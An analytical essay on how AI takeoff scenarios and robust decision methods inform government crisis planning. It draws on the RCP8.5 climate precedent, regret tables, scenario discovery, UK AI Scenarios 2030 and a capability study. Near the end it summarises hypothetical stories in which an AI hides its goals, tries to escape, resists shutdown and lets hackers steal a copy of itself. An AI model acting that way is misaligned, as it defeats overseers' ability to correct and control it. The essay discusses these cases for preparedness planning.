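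The morning's results matter more for anyone who reads a single takeoff story. The experts were giving advice for the next 30 years, and Phadnis and colleagues had assigned their scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so the scenario an expert received was no evidence about which future would arrive. Even so, when experts changed their opinion of a project that looked useful in their scenario, the change was favourable 63 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for all projects. When they changed their opinion of a project that looked wasteful, the change was unfavourable 69 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent overall.

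There are two reasons for caution. The members of each group voted on which projects were useful in their scenario, so part of the link could be due to persuasive colleagues. Some experts may also have kept answering as if their scenario were true.

In another workshop, held for a federal agency, the share of recommendations for the least flexible kind of investment fell from 65 to 50 per cent after the experts considered several scenarios. This supports Wack's view that scenarios can change plans without predicting anything. However, none of the workshops had a control group, and nobody knows whether the new advice was better.

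Adding more scenarios can cause a different error by inflating users' probability estimates. According to *Mind Wide Open*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to imagine many ways in which Canada might break up or stay together. Their probabilities added up to about 100 per cent before the exercise and to an average of 158 per cent afterwards. The experts also raised their estimates for events that never happened, and the most affected were open-minded specialists in the subject. Dividing every estimate by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100 per cent, but it would not correct an estimate that had risen more than the others because its story was more vivid.

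Scenarios can also distort plans even when nobody gives them a probability. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) repeats an argument by the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher about RAND. In 1960, 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios began with a very unlikely surprise attack on the United States. Planning for such an attack encouraged officials to keep weapons ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely. Similarly, a government that rehearses only close AI races with China could come to value speed so highly that it makes an accident more likely.

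Montgomery and Nelson recommend a "minimal rewrite of the future", meaning that scenarios should avoid heroic assumptions about technology or institutions. This would exclude some implausible scenarios, but their examples of what to avoid include machine-learning methods that don't yet exist. AI has changed so much since 2020 that a writer who followed this advice strictly would have missed much of what happened.

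### The climate pathway that became business as usual

The closest precedent for the misuse of a takeoff scenario comes from climate research. Around 2010, researchers chose four Representative Concentration Pathways, which describe how greenhouse gas concentrations could change up to 2100. The number in each name is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. The highest, RCP8.5, was at roughly the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. Keywan Riahi and colleagues, who developed it, assumed a population of about 12 billion, slow income growth, slow technical progress and heavy use of coal.

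Many scientists, officials and journalists nevertheless presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual". It was one possible future without climate policy, but because the three lower pathways looked like futures with varying amounts of policy, people began to treat it as *the* future without policy. Modellers also had a technical reason to use it, because the effects of strong heating are easier to distinguish from natural variation.

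In January 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to this label in a commentary in *Nature*. They wrote that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 would generally require coal use to increase fivefold by the end of the century, which they considered increasingly implausible. They thought the policies then in place would lead to about 3 °C of warming by 2100, compared with nearly 5 °C in RCP8.5. They still considered the pathway useful for studying extreme risks, as long as researchers described it as an unlikely worst case. They acknowledged that natural feedbacks, such as carbon escaping from thawing ground, could add to the warming.

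Later that year, Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 in the journal *PNAS*. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 per cent of the pathway, and that the pathway was also the best match for emissions up to 2050 under existing and announced policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on estimates of land-use emissions, which made up for lower emissions from fossil fuels. Schwalm and his colleagues stood by their conclusion.

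Even a perfect match up to 2020 would be weak evidence about 2100, because pathways take decades to separate. Suppose emissions grow by 1 per cent a year on one path and stay constant on another. After 15 years, cumulative emissions are only 7 per cent higher on the growing path. After 95 years, they are 66 per cent higher, and annual emissions are more than two and a half times as high.

The two sides also had different uses in mind. Schwalm and his colleagues were mainly concerned with risks up to mid-century, and an engineer designing a sea wall for that period has good reason to consider a bad case. But an economist who measures the benefits of climate policy against RCP8.5 will exaggerate them if emissions would have been lower than that even without the policy. AEI, an American think tank, argues that energy scenarios for policymakers need not be forecasts but must be plausible to be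 useful. How plausible depends on the decision, since a sea wall may have to withstand a flood that is very unlikely in any one year.

The next set of climate scenarios, based on the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, kept a scenario with the same heating and paired it with the "Fossil-fueled development" story. It also added a less extreme high case, based on "Regional rivalry". In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change said that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 had a low likelihood, but warned that feedbacks could still lead to high concentrations. It also reported many effects by level of warming, such as 2 or 4 °C, so that readers could use the results without accepting any particular emissions story. For the next round of climate modelling, researchers have chosen a top pathway with lower emissions than the old one.

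*AI 2027* also began as an extreme scenario, which Alexander suggested reading as 80th-percentile fast. His percentile described what the team believed, whereas the one for RCP8.5 ranked it among published scenarios and was never a probability. RCP8.5 later came to look less likely as renewable energy became cheaper, while *AI 2027* moved closer to the AI Futures Project's own forecast, which by November 2026 expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, as in the story. The label on an extreme scenario therefore needs a date, because new evidence can make the scenario more or less extreme.

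### Warning signs in AI work

RCP8.5 became misleading when people repeated its results without the label "upper case". The first check on a citation in AI work is therefore whether it has dropped a condition, as when O'Neill and colleagues applied Acemoglu's estimate for the United States to the whole world. That omission made little difference, but leaving out a definition can matter much more. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A writer who quotes either year as the date when "AI overtakes people", without the definition, can misstate the researchers' forecast by 69 years.

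A number without a range is another bad sign. Someone who copies the ten-month takeoff from Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast into a budget or a wargame should copy the forecast's range too, or explain why the exercise needs only one value.

Dates from a story need particular care, as newspapers' confusion over the title of *AI 2027* showed. A year that comes only from the plot can serve as an assumption in a stress test, but it is not a forecast.

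Several results may agree because they share a source, as happens when wargames start from the race in *AI 2027* and end in a race. Suppose someone gives a fast takeoff a 30 per cent chance, then reads three reports that predict one. If each report is twice as likely to appear when a fast takeoff is coming than when one is not, three independent reports raise the estimate to 77 per cent. If two of them repeat the first, the estimate should rise to only 46 per cent.

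It is hard to judge how much independent evidence AI forecasts in general provide. Sarma and colleagues treat the shift towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models as a stronger signal because the methods are independent, though they warn that all of them have serious limitations. But survey respondents and prediction market traders can read the published models, and they all see the same new AI systems. To find out how much evidence there is, a reader has to trace each date or number to the person who first measured or guessed it, and count those people instead of the reports.

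## Testing a plan against many scenarios

Even after every forecast is traced to its source, the forecast takeoffs still range from a few months to several decades. Planners can prepare for the most likely takeoff or look for a plan that works tolerably well in most of them. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes robust decision making, a method for finding the second kind of plan. The method is designed for deep uncertainty, where people don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely the possible futures are, or how to value the outcomes.

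Predictions made in 1893 show the trouble with single forecasts. That year, the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to predict life in the 1990s. One expected most businesses to communicate by electric transmissions, and another expected three hours to be a long day's work. Some of the essays turned out to be fairly accurate, but nobody in 1893 could have known which ones would be.

In robust decision making, analysts list the possible actions, the uncertain factors, the measures of success and the relationships that connect them. A computer runs each plan through hundreds to millions of combinations of the uncertain factors, and the analysts look for the ones in which the plan fails. They change the plan to deal with those failures, then run it again. Lempert and colleagues would rather include some impossible futures than leave out one that matters. Analysts can remove an implausible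 future later, but they can't test a plan against one they left out.

### Regret

Regret measures how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done. For policy j in future f, it is

regret(j, f) = max performance(j′, f) − performance(j, f)

where j′ runs over every policy on the list. If the results are costs, regret is the policy's cost minus the lowest cost.

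Suppose a government may one day need legal powers and expert teams to contain a dangerous AI system. It can set these up now or wait until AI has automated coding. The table gives invented figures, in billions of pounds, for the total cost of the programme and any crisis damage, with the regret in brackets.

| Policy | Five-year takeoff | One-year takeoff | Three-month takeoff | Largest regret |
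|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 30 (20) | 35 (0) | 60 (0) | 20 |
| Wait | 10 (0) | 40 (5) | 90 (30) | 30 |

Waiting is the better choice in a five-year takeoff because the government has time to find out what it needs, but in a three-month takeoff, a government that waits won't have its teams ready before the crisis is over. A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret should therefore build the teams now.

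This rule, which the statistician L. J. Savage described, has well-known faults. It can give too much weight to an unlikely disaster. If the five-year takeoff had a 90 per cent chance and the three-month takeoff only 1 per cent, the rule would still favour building now, although waiting would cost about £17 billion less on average. The rule also compares only the listed policies. Building now has no regret in a three-month takeoff, but it still costs £60 billion, and a policy that nobody thought of might cost much less.

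Lempert and colleagues therefore use a looser standard, calling a strategy robust if its regret is small across a wide range of futures when judged by several people's values. They also describe the futures in which the strategy does badly, so decision-makers know what risks they are taking.

Robust strategies often change as new information arrives. In this example, the government could pass the laws and appoint a lead agency now, since those take longest, and hire the teams once AI has automated coding. Suppose this staged plan costs £15 billion, £38 billion and £66 billion in the three takeoffs. It is never the cheapest, but its regrets are only £5 billion, £3 billion and £6 billion.

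Analysts can leave probabilities until the end, then calculate how much they would have to change to alter the choice of plan. If the one-year takeoff has a 30 per cent chance, the staged plan is cheapest on average as long as the chance of the three-month takeoff is between 10 and 46 per cent. Two ministers who put that chance at 15 and 40 per cent can therefore both choose the staged plan without resolving their disagreement.

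In their own demonstration, on economic growth and the environment, Lempert and colleagues rejected a series of strategies before finding one that performed well by four different sets of values. This strategy set ten-year environmental targets and adjusted policy every year to meet them, unless the cost became too high. They then asked a group of colleagues to invent surprises and tested the strategy against those too.

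### Scenario discovery

A regret table with a thousand columns is too large to read, so scenario discovery summarises it by finding the conditions that the failures have in common. *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov and Böhm, 2019) describes the usual steps. Analysts draw combinations of inputs evenly from their ranges, run the simulation and mark each run as a failure or a success. An algorithm then looks for a "box", a set of limits on a few inputs, that contains mostly failures. It starts with a box around all the runs and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side, choosing the cut that leaves the highest share of failures inside. Each cut produces a smaller box, and an expert picks one from the series.

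Two measures help with the choice:

coverage = failures in the box / all failures

density = failures in the box / all runs in the box

Suppose analysts simulate the staged plan in 1,000 futures, in which takeoff lasts up to five years and the closest rival is up to a year behind, and the plan fails in 150 of them.

| Box | Runs | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff under one year | 200 | 120 | 80% | 60% |
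| Takeoff under one year and rival less than six months behind | 100 | 90 | 60% | 90% |

The smaller box suggests that the plan fails mainly when a fast takeoff coincides with a close race, so the government might look for ways to keep a rival from catching up. The larger box is better as a warning because it misses fewer of the failures. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) points out that a good box also has to be easy to understand. A box that limits ten inputs at once might fit the data very well but be too complex for a minister to understand.

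Neither measure is a probability. The plan fails in 15 per cent of the runs, but if the analysts had allowed takeoffs of up to ten years, only half as many runs would have had a takeoff under one year, and the failure rate would have dropped without any change in the plan or the world.

The method also needs many runs, because with too few, the edges of the box are partly due to chance. Arzamasov and Böhm trained a statistical model on the available runs and used it to predict the outcomes of many more, which cut the number of simulations needed by 75 per cent on average. A four-hour wargame will never supply enough runs, but a computer model such as the AI Futures Project's could. Analysts could mark every simulation in which a 60-day waiting rule delays superintelligence by less than a month, and see what those simulations have in common.

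### Five stories without a British response

Most sets of AI scenarios are much smaller. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, contains five stories for civil servants to test their policies against. For an earlier set, written in 2023, the office chose five major uncertainties and gave each two extremes, which made 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the final five. The new edition separates job losses from the use of AI, which brings the number of uncertainties to six, and scores each from 1 to 5.

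| Story | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The office gives its scenarios no probabilities and leaves out any UK government response. In "Transformation Economy", for example, only half the people who lose their jobs to AI find new work. Officials can add a retraining scheme to the scenario and ask which jobs it would lead to. If the scenario already included one, officials would have to remove its effects before testing their own.

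Leaving out the government's response makes the stories gloomier than a forecast, since a real government would be unlikely to do nothing during mass unemployment. The omission also suits Britain better than the United States. Britain has limited influence over how fast American companies develop AI, so British officials can reasonably take the speed as given. American policy is one of the main influences on how a takeoff goes, so an American version that left it out could explain little about the race.

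The two endings of *AI 2027* share the same theft, takeoff and two-month Chinese lag, and diverge only when the committee votes on Agent-4. They are useful for thinking about that one decision, but a plan that suits both endings could still fail if the takeoff took five years. The British stories differ from the start and in several ways at once, so they cover a wider range of possibilities.

This variety can make a policy's failure hard to explain. "Take-Off" is the only story with a capability score of 5, and it also has the lowest scores for security and cooperation. If a policy fails there, officials can't tell whether very capable AI, unsafe AI or hostile governments caused the failure. They also have no story for testing a treaty in a takeoff where governments are willing to cooperate. The simplest remedy is to write a variant of "Take-Off" with one score changed.

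Findings that hold in all five stories also need care. The Government Office for Science lists among its main findings that AI will become more capable, but even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than today's, so no story in the set could have contradicted this. The Centre for Future Generations' *'Business-as-usual' AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis* goes further and rules out business as usual because all five of the group's scenarios involve major change. The group may well be right about the change, but five scenarios it chose for their usefulness can't establish that a sixth without it is impossible.

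Users can narrow a set further without noticing what they lose. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the British stories to test its own strategy. It treated highly capable AI as a certainty and used only "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", which let it concentrate on questions such as whether Britain should build or buy its AI. But both of the stories it dropped include a fall in the AI market in 2028, and in "Slow Burn" credit and business investment in Britain shrink as a result. Some AI companies also collapse in "Transformation Economy", but because they lose their customers to two dominant American rivals. None of the three stories the department kept includes a slump across the AI market, so it can't use them to test whether its plans would survive one.

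### Which capabilities a government would need

A government can ask which abilities it would need in many different crises, instead of testing one policy. Mengesha (2026), in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, argues that AI governance concentrates on prevention and pays too little attention to what happens when prevention fails. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026), Mengesha, Collins and three other colleagues tried out a way to fill this gap. They begin with a warning from the COVID-19 pandemic. Influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations for it did not allow for people who spread a disease without symptoms, as many did with COVID-19.

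The team collected 29 scenarios of four kinds: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, they chose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone intends the harm, and looked for a scenario that matched each of the eight combinations of answers. If several matched, they chose the most severe. They wanted variety because an earlier American list of emergency capabilities was based on 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism.

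In this study, a capability is an action applied to a target, such as cutting off an AI system that is already in use. The team listed 65 capabilities and had time to rate 13. For each scenario, they judged whether each capability would meet a need, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, whether it was necessary, how well it would work and how much harm it would do. A capability is necessary if it has no realistic substitute and the response would fail without it or without other measures that depend on it.

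By this rule, some loss-of-control scenarios need as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, and Mengesha and colleagues conclude that the lack of any one could make the whole response fail. If 12 necessary capabilities each had an independent 90 per cent chance of working, all of them would work only 28 per cent of the time. But the conclusion partly follows from the rule. If raters picture the response as a fixed sequence, in which officials detect the problem, agree who is in charge and then cut off the system, they will count every step as necessary. A rater who could think of another way to respond would count fewer capabilities as necessary.

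The team then ranked the capabilities by the share of scenarios in which each one passed a test. They tried five tests to represent governments with different priorities.

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No-regret | helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | helps at least partly, and costs only money and effort |
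| Load-bearing | is necessary and helps at least partly |
| Worst case | is necessary and helps at least partly in a scenario that threatens human existence |

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came out near the top under nearly every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this holds up, a government could start on them before agreeing on which risks are likely or how much risk to accept. It is an attractive idea, and appointing a lead agency for each kind of crisis is cheap. But four of the five rules ask only that a capability help at least partly, so they would tend to agree anyway. Under the rule that demands a decisive effect, institutional mobilisation falls to 4 per cent of scenarios, while cutting off deployed AI systems leads with 32 per cent. (These shares fit 1 and 9 scenarios out of 28, the total that the paper gives in its section on limitations,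 better than they fit 29.)

The ratings also depend on the assumption that the earlier capabilities in a response were missing and the later ones were in place. This makes it easier to judge each capability separately, but it inflates the rating for coordination. A lead agency is very useful if it can order a datacentre to shut down but much less useful without that power, so the "no-regret" investment may achieve little by itself.

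Four of the five authors built the library of scenarios and also did the rating. No capability received more than two ratings. Mengesha and colleagues call their results underpowered and say they consider the ranking tentative. A useful next step would be to give the same scenarios to people who have managed real emergencies and see whether they produce a similar ranking.

The team also compared its scenarios with the five British stories. It gave a scenario a score of 1 if it could happen in a story as written, 0.5 if only a weaker version could, and 0 if the story ruled it out. Every scenario fit at least two of the stories, which the team takes as a sign that the government can't dismiss the resulting needs as outside its own view of the future. That seems fair, but the team also calls the needs "no-regret", which is too strong, because a scenario that fits two stories may be impossible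 in the other three. "Slow Burn" rules out most of the library, apparently leaving about 14 per cent. The team describes this scoring as a first pass, and other people might score the same scenarios differently.

### What a set of scenarios can hide

The British "Take-Off" story shares much with *AI 2027*. The leading AI has hidden goals, a leaked memo suggests that it tried to escape, China is close behind, and leaders dismiss safety concerns because of the race. Mengesha and his colleagues took all their scenarios from published sources, so their library unsurprisingly fits "Take-Off" better than "Slow Burn". Both the British office and the AI Futures Project have also relied on METR's time horizons. Twenty-nine scenarios can therefore contain far fewer than 29 independent ideas about what might go wrong, and a plan that passes all of them may still fail in a way that nobody in this community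 has considered. Adding more combinations of the same factors won't fix this, but asking outsiders to invent surprises, as in the RAND demonstration, might help.

Weighting every scenario equally can also misstate how likely a capability is to be useful. A capability that is useful in four of the five British stories scores 80 per cent, but if the fifth story has a 60 per cent chance of happening, the capability has only a 40 per cent chance of being useful. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that, without explicit weights, the mix of scenarios in the library sets the weights. In the American list, terrorism had a weight of 80 per cent, whether or not anyone intended this. Splitting one cyberattack scenario into two versions would double its influence.

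Planners who don't trust their probabilities can still try several sets of weights. If the ranking of plans stays the same whether "Take-Off" has a weight of 5 or 50 per cent, they don't need to argue about the number. If the ranking changes, they know that their disagreement about that weight matters.

Counting scenarios can also lead a government to prepare for mild crises and neglect the worst. Only seven of the scenarios in the capability study threaten human existence. The capabilities needed only in those seven all belong to one family, used to contain AI by cutting off its computing power, infrastructure, models or deployment. A government that bought the most widely useful capabilities first could run out of money before buying any of these, and its score would still look excellent. Savage's rule has the opposite fault, because a single terrible scenario can determine which plan it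 favors.

For this reason, it makes sense to keep a separate budget for the worst cases. Mengesha and colleagues recommend looking for both capabilities that are valuable in many futures and cheap protection against the most severe ones. Officials would still have to decide how much to spend on each, and they can't settle that by counting scenarios.

### The case for one detailed story

A grid of parameters can combine a fast takeoff, three American rivals and a shutdown of the leading AI without anyone asking how they fit together. Someone who writes that combination as a story has to explain what happens next.

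*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* is a good example. It adds OpenBrain's two American rivals to *AI 2027* and makes Agent-4 resist being shut down. It keeps the dates the same, because changing too many things at once would make it hard to tell which change caused which outcome. It also makes some smaller changes, including a more competent American government, so the comparison is imperfect.

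The rivals give OpenBrain a reason to refuse a voluntary pause, but they also make a compulsory shutdown easier. The two rivals merge, and the government has their AI and Agent-4 test each other. When the president orders Agent-4 shut off, the country still has another very capable AI, so it loses less than it would have in the original story. A model with a single parameter for "competitive pressure" would probably not capture both effects.

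The story also shows why the order comes too late. Agent-4 expects it may be caught, so it uses its role in OpenBrain's cybersecurity to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. In a grid, an AI's theft and its shutdown would probably be separate yes-or-no parameters. The story connects them, so a security team knows to check whether the AI that guards its network could let hackers in.

Lempert and colleagues also value stories, which they consider unmatched at helping people imagine a future different from the present, but they object to relying on one or a few of them to choose a policy. Stories and scenario discovery work well together. A story can suggest a parameter that the modellers left out, such as whether a government has a second AI to fall back on. Scenario discovery can then find the conditions under which a plan fails most often, and a writer can turn those conditions into the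 next story. If the writer can't find a believable way for them to occur together, the modellers should check whether that part of the grid belongs in the test.
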